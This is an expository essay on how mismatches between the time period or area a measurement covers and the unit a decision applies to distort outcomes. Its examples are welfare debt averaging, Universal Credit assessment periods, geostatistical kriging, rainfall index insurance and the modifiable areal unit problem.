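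Averaging quarterly wages to find undeclared work is an even stricter test than Robodebt's. Under Australian rules, a person with very low annual pay could have an average below the free area and avoid a debt. A search for undeclared work has, in effect, a cutoff of zero, and the average is above zero whenever there were any wages in the quarter. Averaging will therefore contradict the declaration of every honest claimant who did paid work in the quarter but declared none for the weeks of the claim.

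After complaints about false accusations, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, as of May 2017, reviewers had re-examined 14,454 of the cases that the computer had identified with some staff involvement, and had reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%). In 72% of the reversals, about 4,950 cases, the original finding relied on wages averaged over an entire quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

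The agency reversed the averaged cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which was often difficult to get. A reversal therefore did not prove that the claimant had been honest, and some claimants may have worked in the weeks they claimed. The 72% measures how often averaging had left a finding without adequate support. Staff involvement did not prevent these errors, though the agency does not explain what staff checked.

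According to the final totals in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 cases that it had referred to an investigator. The difference does not measure the value of an investigator, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

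The 72% also does not apply to the fully automated group, for which the agency published no breakdown. The agency's final account suggests that the proportion was lower in that group. According to that account, most of the reversals across the whole review involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Some of the others resulted from averaging wages over a quarter. The agency expected to refund more than $20.8 million in total.

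### Two salaries in one assessment period

Britain's Universal Credit shows that precise data do not prevent a mismatch. Employers report each wage payment to the tax authority, which passes the information to the Department for Work and Pensions. The benefit's monthly assessment periods start on the date of the claim, and two monthly salary payments can fall into the same period, as with the four-weekly wage in the Citizens Advice example.

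Danielle Johnson worked in a school canteen and earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day of each month. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the day before the last day of the next. When a month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer paid her early, and the payment fell into the previous period. The software then counted two salaries in one period and none in the next.

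In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the judges considered her case with those of three other working mothers. Each could earn a certain amount, the work allowance, before her benefit began to fall. At the 2018 allowance of £192, with a taper of 63 pence in the pound, the effect of a shifted payday on Johnson's benefit over two periods was as follows:

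| | One salary in each period | Two salaries, then none |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings counted | £472, then £472 | £944, then £0 |
| Earnings above the work allowance | £280, then £280 | £752, then £0 |
| Reduction in benefit | £176.40, then £176.40 | £473.76, then £0 |
| Total reduction | £352.80 | £473.76 |

Her pay is the same in both columns, but she loses £120.96 in the second because she has no earnings to set against the second month's allowance. In 2018, someone with her dates and a payday on the last day of the month had four periods with no salary. That would cost about £484, close to the £500 a year that Johnson mentioned in her evidence. *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers's commentary on the case, puts the loss from four such shifts at £1,168 at 2020 rates. That is the full value of the allowances; with the 63% taper, the benefit lost would be £736.

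The payments also varied widely. One of the women, Claire Woods, received £64.91 for a period with two salaries and £1,281.19 for one with none. She had to use food banks, and she was reluctant to accept a promotion because two of the higher salaries in one period would have ended her benefit for that month.

The department accepted that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy purpose, but argued that fixing it would do more harm. It said that an assessment period was a legal construct that need not match a calendar month, and that the women's employers paid them irregularly. It also said that a system for millions of people needed simple, fixed rules, which would always produce some hard cases, and that the calculation had to remain automatic. An official estimated that changing the software would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a case by hand would take about an hour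 and a half.

A lower court had ruled in the women's favour, reading the regulations as already requiring an adjustment. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading because the regulations based earned income on the "actual amounts received" in a period. A general duty to work out which period each payment belonged to would also affect bonuses, commission and tradesmen's advance payments, and computers could not make all those judgements.

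The court nevertheless held that the failure to make a narrow exception was irrational, a ground on which legal challenges rarely succeed. The department had chosen monthly periods because most people are paid monthly, so the women were typical of the workers the system was designed for. The regulations already contained exceptions for other groups. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and the judges did not accept that the software could not be programmed to recognise a payday close to the end of a period. The problem might affect 85,000 claimants, who could not change the dates of their periods. It also discouraged work, which the benefit was meant to encourage.

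Johnson's salary was the same every month, so averaging her earnings over the two periods would have given the correct £472 for each. The legislation allowed for averages, but the officials who designed the benefit in 2011 and 2012 recommended using actual receipts in straightforward cases, to reflect the cash coming into a household. People whose earnings suddenly stop get help sooner this way.

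The government decided not to appeal and promised legislation. Hall's *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, written in August 2020 for the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that had supported the case, set out two possible remedies. The department could move one of the two wages into the next period, or give affected claimants a single short period that would shift all their later dates away from payday. Amending regulations in November 2020 allowed the department to count one of the wages in a different period. The change covers only monthly pay, so it does not help the four-weekly worker in the Citizens Advice example.

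### Where a longer period is acceptable

An annual figure can be a good reason to ask about someone's income. If a person on benefit all year declared 3,000 dollars and employers reported 20,000, there is probably something to explain, and before Robodebt such gaps helped compliance officers decide which files to open. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Human Services, worried about the accuracy of the amounts, similarly proposed that letters under the new scheme mention a possible debt without giving a value. The director developing the scheme objected that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Much of the expected saving depended on completing most cases without an officer.

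An average can be the best available estimate when a proper search has failed to find fortnightly income figures. Australian benefit agencies had used averaging since long before Robodebt, generally in such cases and often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that overestimates were apparently few and complaints fewer still. However, officers had already investigated those cases, so these results are weak evidence for averaging in files that nobody had examined.

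Supporters of Robodebt tried to extend this last-resort argument to the scheme. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that officials could rely on averaged income if a recipient had been given the chance to provide better information and had not done so. The Royal Commission noted that the lawyer had cited no legislation or case law. Some officials also expected reviews and appeals to deal with inaccurate debts. Both arguments hold only if people receive the letter, understand it and still have payslips from years before.

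Some benefits are legally assessed by the year, so an annual income figure is at the right resolution. Services Australia's guide gives the example of Youth Allowance, a payment for young people. In 2016 it fell by 20 cents for every dollar of parental income above 51,027 dollars a year, so the fortnight in which the parents earned the money did not matter. Farm Household Allowance, for farmers in hardship, can start from an estimate of business income, which officials reconcile with the actual figure at the end of the financial year.

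These rules avoid the mismatch but delay help. Officials normally based a payment in December 2016 on parental income from the financial year that ended in June 2015. They could use the following year's income if it had changed substantially, but a family whose income collapsed in late 2016 would still have had to wait.

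## How a measurement changes with the area it covers

Dividing a year's wages by 26 removes the differences between fortnights, which the benefit rules depend on. Averaging rainfall, pollution or the metal content of rock over an area also removes local differences, and a larger area usually hides more. The area, volume or period that a measurement covers is called its support. Statisticians call the task of inferring values for one support from data measured on another the change-of-support problem, and the first methods for it came from mining.

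### Drill cores and blocks of ore

A mining company samples the ground by drilling cores, which are cylinders of rock a few centimetres wide. It digs the rock in blocks that weigh many tonnes and decides whether to send each one to the mill or the waste heap. The core is the data unit and the block is the decision unit. Manchuk and Deutsch (2009) explain in *Multivariate Change of Support* that usually nobody has sampled at the scale of a block, so engineers work out block statistics from much smaller samples.

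Treating a core's grade as the grade of its block causes a predictable error. Suppose the cores in a gold mine average 5 grams per tonne, and the grades of blocks have half the variance of the grades of cores. A core with a grade of 9 probably hit a rich spot, and the rest of its block is likely to be poorer. Such blocks average 7 grams per tonne, because a block's expected grade is only half as far from the mine's average as its core's grade. A company that relied on single cores would mill many blocks that were poorer than it expected and throw away rock that was better than its cores suggested.

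In 1951, the South African mining engineer Danie Krige published a correction that took a weighted average of two numbers, the average of the samples in one section of the mine and the average of the whole orebody. In the example above, each would get a weight of one half. South African engineers came to call the phenomenon he corrected for the "regression effect", according to *Regression revisited (again)* (2015). In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the French mathematician Georges Matheron turned Krige's work into a general theory and named the resulting method kriging.

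### Points, areas and the conversions between them

Geostatistics, the branch of statistics that grew out of this work, dealt for a long time mainly with predicting large blocks from small samples. Gotway Crawford and Young, in *Change of support*, point out that mining blocks are rectangular, which keeps the calculations fairly easy. Other fields have awkward shapes and often need to go the other way. Public health data, for example, may be totals for postal codes when the researcher wants to know about individuals. The 2002 review by the same two statisticians, as Paige presents it, sorts the problem by what the data describe and what the analyst wants to know. These are the main cases, with examples:

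| The data describe | The analyst wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Another point | Rainfall at a farm between two gauges |
| Points | An area | The grade of a block from drill cores |
| An area | Points inside it | A household's income from its district's average |
| Areas | Areas with other boundaries | Lead levels in Flint from ZIP code figures |

Gotway Crawford and Young call converting data to larger units upscaling, to smaller units downscaling, and between overlapping units side-scaling. Real conversions often mix these, so Zhukov and colleagues proposed a score for how neatly one set of units fits inside another. For each unit that has data, the analyst finds the share of its area that falls in each target unit, then adds up the squares of those shares. A unit that lies wholly inside a target unit scores 1, and a unit split evenly between two scores 0.5. The map's score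 is the average across the units that have data. In the US state of Georgia, the conversion from voting precincts to congressional districts scores 0.98. Conversions down to precincts, from congressional districts or large grid cells, score between 0.01 and 0.05.

### Why averages vary less than points

The variance of an average depends on how closely the values inside it move together. Covariance measures this for a pair of values: it is the average product of their deviations from their means. For a block *B* with *n* points, the variance of the block's average is:

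$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Z_B) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}(Z_i, Z_j)$$

The variance of a block's average is the average covariance over all pairs of points in the block, including each point paired with itself. For example, suppose a square of land has four rain gauges, rainfall at each has a variance of 1, and any two gauges have a covariance of one third. There are 16 pairs. Four of them pair a gauge with itself and contribute 1 each, and the other 12 contribute one third each. The total is 8, so the variance of the square's average rainfall is 8 divided by 16, or 0.5.

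If the four gauges were unrelated, the variance of their average would be 0.25, and if they always agreed it would stay at 1. Rainfall normally lies between these extremes, because nearby places share storms and distant ones often do not. The average over a small square therefore varies almost as much as a single gauge's reading, and enlarging the square adds more distant pairs of points, which lowers the variance. A long, thin strip contains more distant pairs than a square of the same area, so its average varies less.

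Averaging over a block hides the variance among the points inside it, but those points still vary. *Update on program for change of support* (2011), which uses drill cores and truckloads as its examples, splits the variance of points in the same way that the variance of household incomes is split in the relief programme. In the four-gauge example, the between-unit share of the variance is 0.5.

These formulas worked well in a North Sea oil field. Frykman and Deutsch (2003), in *A Short Note on Geostatistical Scaling Laws*, compared two measurements of porosity, the percentage of a rock that is empty space, over 18 metres of a well in Danish chalk. One set came from core samples 2 centimetres tall. The other came from an instrument lowered down the well, which in effect averages over about 60 centimetres. Porosity had a variance of 4.02 in the cores and 2.23 in the instrument readings. Using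 only the pattern in the cores, the formulas predicted 2.29 for the instrument.

Frykman and Deutsch also ran the calculation backwards to find the averaging length at which the predicted variance would match the instrument's. They got 62 centimetres, close to what engineers expected from the way the tool works. Both variances were correct for the same rock, and the support of the second measurement could be inferred from the difference between them. Frykman and Deutsch warn that the formulas need a quantity that averages linearly, such as porosity but not permeability, which measures how easily fluid flows through rock.

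### A trigger on the wrong support

How often a fixed trigger is met depends on the variance of the measurements, which changes with the area each one covers. Suppose an insurer pays out when seasonal rainfall is more than 1.5 standard deviations below normal, using the standard deviation for single fields. Suppose also that rainfall is normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for a field and 0.5 for the average over the surrounding grid square.

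| | Single field | Grid square |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.71 |
| Trigger, in standard deviations of its own support | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| Share of seasons below the trigger | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Frequency | 1 season in 15 | 1 season in 59 |

If the insurer applies the trigger to the grid square's average, it pays about a quarter as often as a single field falls below the trigger. It pays in only 16% of the seasons when a given field does. The insurer could also make the opposite mistake and apply a trigger designed for grid squares to single fields. A trigger set 1.06 field standard deviations below normal would pay in 6.7% of seasons when applied to grid squares, but in 14% when applied to single fields.

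An insurer can correct how often it pays by choosing the right trigger for each size of area, but this does not ensure that the payments come in the right seasons. With a trigger of 1.06, the square qualifies in 6.7% of seasons, as often as a field does with a trigger of 1.5, so the insurer's total payments look right. However, the square qualifies in only 43% of the seasons when a particular field is below its own trigger, so the farmer goes unpaid in the other 57%.

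### Block kriging

Block kriging predicts the average of a block from measurements at points. The prediction is a weighted average of the measurements, with the weights chosen to make the expected squared error as small as possible. The analyst first estimates how quickly places become unlike one another with distance. The usual tool is the semivariogram, written γ, which is half the average squared difference between values at two places a given distance apart. The weights λ then come from these equations, with one equation of the first kind for each measurement *i*:

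$$\sum_{k}\lambda_k\,\gamma(s_i - s_k) + m = \bar\gamma(s_i, B), \qquad \sum_{k}\lambda_k = 1$$

Here γ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ₖ) is the semivariogram between measured places *i* and *k*, γ̄(*s*ᵢ, *B*) is its average between place *i* and every point in the block, and *m* is an extra unknown that makes the weights add up to 1. Cores close to the block get more weight. Cores close to each other share weight because their information largely overlaps.

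Suppose a thin vein of ore contains a block one metre long. A core from the middle of the block has a grade of 4 grams per tonne, and a second core, 1.5 metres along the vein from the first, has a grade of 10. If the semivariogram rises in proportion to distance, the weights on the two cores are 11/12 and 1/12, so the predicted grade of the block is 4.5. The predicted grade at the spot where the first core came from is 4, its measured value. The two predictions use the same data and equations but differ because one is for a point and the other is for a metre of rock.

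Block kriging also gives an expected error for each prediction. The error is usually smaller for a block than for a point, because averaging cancels out some of the variation inside the block. The method assumes that the grade has the same underlying mean everywhere in the area and that the semivariogram depends only on the distance, and perhaps direction, between two places. Gotway Crawford and Young add that the calculated error may be too small, because it does not fully reflect the uncertainty in estimating the semivariogram.

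Paige distinguishes the share of a block's points that lie below a cutoff from the chance that the block's average does. If 40% of a block is rich enough to mill but the average is clearly below the cutoff, the chance that the whole block qualifies is close to zero. One way to apply the cutoff to the whole block, which is the unit the company will dig, is to simulate many versions of the rock that agree with the measured cores, average each version over the block, and count how often the average passes.

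### Area-to-point kriging

In *A Geostatistical Framework for Area-to-Point Spatial Interpolation*, Kyriakidis uses the same equations in the other direction, to predict values at points from area averages. The covariance between two districts is the average covariance over all pairs of points with one point in each district. The covariance between a district and a single point is the average covariance between that point and all points in the district. A common shortcut is to treat each district's average as a measurement taken at the district's centre, which ignores the district's size and shape.

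If a district's known value has no error and the analyst calculates the covariances in full, the predictions for the points in the district average to that value. This is because averaging the equations over all points in district A gives the equations for predicting district A's average. The data already include that average, so the best prediction is the average itself. Geographers and statisticians call this rule coherence or mass balance, among other names.

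For example, suppose each of the relief programme's two districts consists of two neighbourhoods, with all four neighbourhoods in a row, and the correlation between neighbourhoods' average incomes halves with each step along the row. The programme knows only that district A averages 900 and district B 1,100. Treating neighbourhoods as points, area-to-point kriging gives these predictions:

| Neighbourhood | Weight on district A | Weight on district B | Predicted income |
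|---|---|---|---|
| A, far from B | 1.1 | −0.1 | 880 |
| A, next to B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 920 |
| B, next to A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1,080 |
| B, far from A | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1,120 |

The kriging predictions still average to 900 and 1,100, but they slope across the border instead of jumping. The programme's cutoff is 1,000, so every household gets the same decision as before. The expected squared error also hardly improves. If a neighbourhood's income has a variance of 1, the error is 0.25 when each neighbourhood is given its district's average and 0.24 with kriging.

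Kyriakidis shows that copying a district's average to every point inside it, as the relief programme does, is the kriging solution when points are uncorrelated. He considers that assumption much harder to accept than the more familiar one that values are uniform across each district. Neighbouring places usually resemble each other, so kriging can do better than copying the average, by an amount that depends on how strong the resemblance is.

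### Why splitting an average is harder

Many sets of fine values have the same average. Neighbourhood incomes of 880 and 920 are consistent with district A's figure, and so are 500 and 1,300. Checking that predictions add up correctly therefore confirms only that they agree with the data used to make them. Averaging fine values into a coarse one gives a single result once the analyst has chosen the weights, as long as the small units cover the whole of the larger one.

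The semivariogram is also harder to estimate from coarse data. Drill cores a metre apart show how much grades differ over a metre, but district averages don't show how much two neighbouring houses typically differ, so the analyst has to choose a short-distance model that the data cannot fully test. Kyriakidis describes inferring the point-level pattern from area data as a difficult problem in itself.

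Recent methods bring in other data. *Areal Disaggregation* (2026) combines local characteristics, similarity between neighbouring areas and the make-up of the population to estimate survey results for areas smaller than those the survey identifies. Its methods depend more heavily on local characteristics than ordinary small-area estimates do. The researchers conclude that coarse data cannot reveal differences between small areas that follow no pattern in space or in the other variables. They applied the methods to a 2021 time-use survey whose published records gave only each person's broad administrative region. They could not check those estimates directly against finer results, and they note that this is when people most need such methods.

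*Scalable coarse-to-fine spatial downscaling* (2026) keeps the requirement that fine predictions match the known totals or averages, and adds estimates of uncertainty. Those estimates may be the most useful output for making decisions. If households with incomes under 1,000 qualify for a payment, a predicted income of 920 with a likely error of 20 supports paying, but the same prediction with a likely error of 400 gives little indication of which side of the cutoff the household is on.

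### Rainfall insurance and basis risk

Some insurance pays according to a measurement, or index, instead of an assessment of the policyholder's loss. Basis risk is the risk that the index does not match that loss. *Make it rain*, a briefing from the poverty research network J-PAL, gives the example of a farmer in a drought who receives nothing because enough rain fell at the weather station. MRR Innovation Lab's *Innovations in Index Insurance* stresses that such farmers are worse off than without insurance, because they have paid the premium as well as suffered the loss. It suggests audits for farmers who believe the index has failed. Basis risk also includes payments to farmers with no loss, which raise the cost of the scheme.

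The US Department of Agriculture runs a large programme of this type for pasture, rangeland and forage. It started as a pilot in 2007, covered the continental United States from 2016, and had paid out almost 9 billion dollars by late 2025, according to Virginia Tech's *New research shows how farmers can be left dry by rainfall insurance* (2025). The programme divides the country into grid squares of 0.25 degrees, about 17 miles on each side. Ranchers choose which two-month periods to insure, and a coverage level between 70% and 90% of normal rainfall. The index is the square's rainfall in that period divided by its historical average for the same period. If the index falls below the coverage level, the payment is this share of the insured value:

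$$\text{share paid} = \frac{\text{coverage level} - \text{index}}{\text{coverage level}}$$

With 90% coverage and an index of 60%, the programme pays a third of the insured value for the period. The calculation involves two changes of support. Weather station readings are first converted into values for grid squares, and the programme then gives every ranch in a square the same index. The square is the data unit, the insured land is the decision unit and the index is an assigned value.

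### The Texas simulation

In *Rain check*, Benami, Ramanujan and Cecil (2025) re-simulated the programme in Texas with finer data for 2012 to 2023. Texas had about 36% of all policies and had received 1.69 billion dollars in payouts, more than any other state. The programme's own data, CPC, were interpolated from the records of thousands of weather stations. The finer data, CHIRPS, have a grid of 0.05 degrees, or about 3 miles, so 25 cells normally fit into one insurance square. CHIRPS estimates rainfall from how long satellites observe cold cloud tops, then adjusts the estimates using station records. The researchers calculated both indices in the same way, with historical averages that began in 1981.

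They first measured how much rainfall varied among the 25 cells inside each square, using the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. In most squares it was typically between 3% and 13%. The statewide average was nearly 8% for the periods between January and April and under 6% for May and June. The areas with the most variation changed with the season, though the Gulf coast was often among them.

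For 2021, at the usual coverage level of 90%, CHIRPS and CPC gave different payment decisions in about 13% of 304,755 comparisons, which covered 27,705 fine cells over 11 two-month periods. This percentage is the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the same rule is run on data of another resolution. CHIRPS triggered payments more often in the middle of Texas, while CPC triggered them more often in the east and west.

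To estimate payout amounts, the researchers needed the number of insured acres, which the government publishes by county, so they had to make another change of support, from grid squares to counties. Rockwall County, for example, has 8% of its land in one square and 92% in another, so they weighted the two squares by 0.08 and 0.92, which in effect assumes that insured land is spread evenly over the county. For 2021, simulated payouts were $165.5 million with the CPC data and $108.3 million with CHIRPS, about 35% less. Over the whole period, yearly payouts with CHIRPS ranged from 46% to 83% of those with CPC.

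The simulation reproduces the real programme only roughly. With the CPC data, its totals ranged from 83% to 134% of the recorded payouts, depending on the year, and were closer to them from 2018 onwards. The researchers kept premiums and enrolment fixed, so the 57.2 million is not a forecast of what ranchers would lose. An insurer that adopted CHIRPS would recalculate its premiums, and ranchers might then change their coverage or leave.

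### What caused the difference

Most of the difference in payments came from places where both datasets triggered a payment. Grazing land accounted for $49.5 million of the 2021 gap, and a net $47.4 million of that came from these places. The CPC data more often contained very low index values, and a lower index means a larger payment. With 90% coverage, an index of 60% pays 33% of the insured value and an index of 70% pays 22%. With 70% coverage, an index of 60% pays 14% and an index of 70% pays nothing, so the datasets diverged most at the lowest coverage levels.

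Block averages vary less than the points inside them, so averaging alone should leave coarser data with fewer extreme values, yet here the coarser dataset had more. Resolution therefore cannot explain the direction of the gap. The two datasets also differ in how they estimate rainfall, as Benami and colleagues acknowledge. The extremes may arise because, where stations are sparse, the value for a whole grid square closely follows one or two of them and so varies almost as much as rainfall at a single point. The choice of historical period is a less likely cause, because starting the CPC averages in 1948, as the programme does, had little effect on the results.

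The 13% flip rate probably also mixes the two causes. Suppose the index for a square varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 40 points around its average of 100, and the indices of the cells inside it vary around the square's value with a standard deviation of 7 points, in line with the variation that the researchers found. If both are normally distributed, the finer grid would change only about 5% of decisions at 90% coverage. Even that may be too high, because some variation inside a square is permanent, such as one side always being wetter than the other, and the index removes permanent differences by dividing each cell's rainfall by its own average.

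Averaging the CHIRPS cells up to the size of an insurance square and comparing the result with the original cells would isolate the effect of resolution. Benami and colleagues included a coarsened version of CHIRPS in their sensitivity analyses, but the 13% and the $57.2 million both come from comparing two different datasets.

### Whether the finer data are closer to the truth

A rancher's field is much closer in size to a 3-mile cell than to a 17-mile square, which favours the finer data. Elinor Benami, in Virginia Tech's account of the study, compares the grid to a giant rain gauge, which becomes a poorer guide to any one farm as it gets larger. But the value in a fine cell is an estimate. Few cells contain a weather station, so the detail comes largely from satellite observations of clouds and a model that estimates rainfall from them. Model errors can create differences between cells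 that don't exist on the ground, especially in hilly country or where stations are scarce. Oasis LMF's *Weather index*, the documentation for an insurance model that uses CHIRPS, advises users to test the data against local observations because its accuracy varies by region.

Benami and colleagues do not claim that CHIRPS is more accurate. Deciding between the datasets would require records of forage losses to compare with the rainfall estimates, and nobody collects such records widely enough. The few local comparisons concern the existing programme. One that the researchers cite, covering three university ranches in Nebraska and Kansas, found that the programme would have failed to pay for 26% to 43% of losses. A comparison in California put the uncompensated share at up to 39%. Those figures are evidence of serious basis risk, but they do not show how much of it a smaller grid would remove.

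Some of it would remain even with perfect rainfall data for every field. The index uses total rainfall over two months, and two inches of rain may affect grass differently if they fall in the first week, the last week or evenly throughout. This is a mismatch in time, like those in the benefit systems, and changing the map would not fix it. The researchers suggest using disagreements between the datasets to decide where to place new ground instruments. Where the datasets agree, an extra gauge is less likely to change a payment, although both could be wrong in the same way.

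The programme has since changed its data but not its grid. The USDA Risk Management Agency (2026) announced that it would replace CPC with data from the National Centers for Environmental Information (NCEI) on 31 August 2026 for pasture, rangeland and forage. It kept the squares to limit the effect on producers, and reported that overall loss ratios, which compare payouts with premiums, were nearly identical under the new source. Those ratios cover the whole programme, so ranchers in particular squares may still be paid more or less than before. The policy text for the 2027 crop year refers to the new source (Flournoy, 2026, *Rainfall Index Crop Insurance Policy Changes*). The programme expanded to Hawaii in 2024 and uses a grid of 0.05 degrees there.

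NCEI's *USDA Gridded Data* (2026) explains that each value for an insurance square is the simple average of the values in the 1/24-degree boxes within it. A full square contains 36 boxes. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of resolution, because an evaluator could apply the payment rule to both the boxes and their average, using the same stations, method and historical period. The comparison would show how many decisions depend on grid size, but determining which decisions were right would still require measurements on the ranches.

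## How redrawing boundaries changes the result

The US rainfall insurance programme kept its 17-mile squares when it changed its data. If it shifted the grid eight miles east, each square would average rainfall over different land, and some ranches would get a different index. Geographers call this dependence on how the map is divided the modifiable areal unit problem. The scale effect is the change in results from using larger or smaller zones, and the zoning effect is the change from moving the boundaries while keeping the same number of zones.

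Both effects appear in the relief programme. Suppose its eight households keep their homes and incomes, and only the district boundaries move.

| Map | District averages | Households paid | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original districts A and B | 900 and 1,100 | 600, 700, 800, 1,500 | 3 of 8 |
| A gives up its household on 1,500 and gains B's on 700 | 700 and 1,300 | 600, 700, 700, 800 | 1 of 8 |
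| A gives up its household on 800 and gains B's on 1,200 | 1,000 and 1,000 | None | 5 of 8 |
| A and B each split into two | 650, 1,150, 800 and 1,400 | 600, 700, 700, 900 | 1 of 8 |

The household on 700 that began in district B gets a payment on two of these maps and nothing on the other two. Moving from the first map to the third changes half of all decisions. The total variance of income stays the same, but the share that lies between districts is 8% on the first map, 69% on the second and zero on the third.

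Redrawing boundaries can also change the pattern on a printed map. Mennis draws ten points and divides the area into four zones in two ways. One division puts two, two, three and three points in the zones, and the points seem concentrated in the west. The other puts four, four, two and none in the zones, and the points seem concentrated in the north and south. *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data*, a University of Leeds paper, remarks that a cartographer could produce almost endless alternative maps even with the same data, colours and class intervals.

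### Early experiments

Gehlke and Biehl (1934) correlated juvenile delinquency with monthly rents in Cleveland's census tracts, then merged neighbouring tracts into larger areas and repeated the calculation. The correlation was −0.50 across 252 tracts and −0.76 across 25 areas, although no rent or offence had changed. A single tract may have low rents but few teenagers. Many such local peculiarities cancel out in a larger area, so the broad pattern that rents and delinquency share stands out more clearly. For this reason, larger zones usually strengthen correlations.

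Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, credits the problem's name to the geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor, whose 1979 study was titled "A million or so correlation coefficients". They compared the Republican share of the 1968 vote with the share of elderly residents in Iowa's 99 counties and found a correlation of 0.35. They then grouped the counties into six zones in several plausible ways. The correlation was 0.27 for the existing congressional districts, 0.48 for districts the Republicans had proposed, 0.63 for the Democrats' proposal and 0.86 for a grouping by urban and rural type.

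Thousands of random, computer-generated groupings of Iowa's counties produced correlations that covered almost the whole possible range. This doesn't seem to result from anything peculiar to Iowa's voters, because *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* reports that artificial data on the same county map behaved similarly.

Openshaw wrote in 1984 that the problem was "one of the most important unresolved problems left in spatial analysis". Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) considered this still true. Experiments had shown that results could change a lot, but not what limited the change. Huang proves several limits, which depend on whether the person drawing the zones can see the data, how much variance the zones hide and how the variables are spread over the map.

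### Boundaries drawn with sight of the data

Huang simulated two variables over a square region, with a correlation of 0.35 at the finest scale. He divided the region into 400 small units and grouped these into 20 contiguous zones. With one set of compact zones, the correlation between zone averages was 0.66. A computer search for the lowest correlation found another set of 20 zones that gave −0.95. Depending on the grouping, the same 400 units could give any correlation from −0.95 to 1.00.

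The general theorem is that, with three or more zones of any chosen sizes, someone who sees the data can draw a map that gives any correlation between zone averages from −1 to 1. It assumes that the mapmaker can divide the population as finely as necessary and that the two variables are not exact linear functions of each other. With only two zones, the correlation is always 1 or −1 if both variables' averages differ between the zones, because two points lie on a line.

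The proof starts by assigning every place partly to each zone, for example 40% to zone 1, 35% to zone 2 and 25% to zone 3. If the percentages are the same everywhere, all zones have the same averages. Raising zone 1's percentage where the first variable is high and the second is low, and lowering it elsewhere to compensate, raises zone 1's average for the first variable and lowers its average for the second. By adjusting the percentages, the mapmaker can line up the zone averages in any pattern. A theorem from 1951 then guarantees that some real division of the map, with every place wholly in one zone, has exactly the same averages. Small differences between zones are enough, because a correlation measures how well the averages line up, regardless of how far apart they are.

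Requiring every zone to be in one piece hardly limits the correlations that redrawing can produce. Huang draws zones as long lanes that wind side by side across the whole map, and by varying the width of each lane from place to place, he can get as close as he likes to any correlation. In one test, the variables had a fine-scale correlation of 0.88, and three connected zones gave either −0.91 or 0.90, depending on how they were drawn. Census tracts are not infinitely divisible, so real maps can only approximate the theorem, and Huang has not proved how closely. His 20-zone example suggests that a few hundred units are enough to produce most of the range of correlations.

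Few officials would draw winding lanes, but an analyst who tries many ordinary maps and reports the one with the best result is also using the data to choose zones. Only statistics that depend solely on the overall average are unaffected by the choice of map. In the relief programme, the overall average is 1,000 on every map, but the number of households paid ranges from zero to four.

### Variance hidden inside the zones

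The fine-scale correlation does limit the zonal correlation when the zones hide little variance. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of the two variables' variance that lie inside zones, so that each is 1 minus the between-unit share. If *r* is the fine-scale correlation, Huang's identity, a version of which the sociologist W. S. Robinson published in 1950, gives the zonal correlation:

$$r_{\text{zones}} = \frac{r - \sqrt{ab}\; r_{\text{inside}}}{\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}}$$

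Suppose two variables have a fine-scale correlation of 0.35, and 20% of each variable's variance lies inside zones. The correlation between their zone averages is (0.35 − 0.2 × *r*<sub>inside</sub>) / 0.8, where *r*<sub>inside</sub> is the correlation between the two variables' deviations from those averages. If *r*<sub>inside</sub> is also 0.35, averaging leaves the correlation unchanged. If it is −1, the zonal correlation rises to 0.69, and if it is 1, the zonal correlation falls to 0.19.

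Huang also gives the largest possible gap as a single number, 0.34 in this case. Applied in both directions, it would allow anything from 0.01 to 0.69. A value of 0.69 can occur, but the identity rules out values below 0.19 because no inside correlation exceeds 1.

| Share of each variable's variance inside zones | Lowest zonal correlation | Highest zonal correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
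| 10% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 50% | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| 68% or more | −1.00 | 1.00 |

All rows assume a fine-scale correlation of 0.35. The limit is useful when zones are nearly uniform, which is rare for data about people. In the PISA science tests, 69% of the variation lay within schools on average. If a second variable had the same share of its variation within schools, a correlation of 0.35 between students could occur with any correlation between school averages.

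Small, compact zones have the least variance within them. If a variable changes smoothly from place to place, halving the diameter of the zones cuts the main part of Huang's limit on the gap between zonal and individual correlations to a quarter. In a test on a map 512 pixels wide, the correlation was 0.896 for squares 64 pixels wide and 0.878 for single pixels. For squares 16 pixels wide, the gap was only 0.001. The limit shrinks less for rougher variables, and for some of them halving the diameter only halves it. Air temperature is fairly smooth, but household income can differ sharply between neighbors, so much of its variance would remain within even very small zones.

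### Boundaries drawn without regard to the data

Most official zones were not drawn to produce a particular correlation. For regular grids, fixed administrative areas and randomly placed zones, the range of possible correlations depends on how the two variables vary over short and long distances. For example, house prices and traffic noise might both be higher in cities than in the countryside, while within a city, houses are cheaper on noisy streets. Prices and noise would then be negatively correlated from street to street but positively correlated from region to region, and averaging over many streets would leave only the positive correlation.

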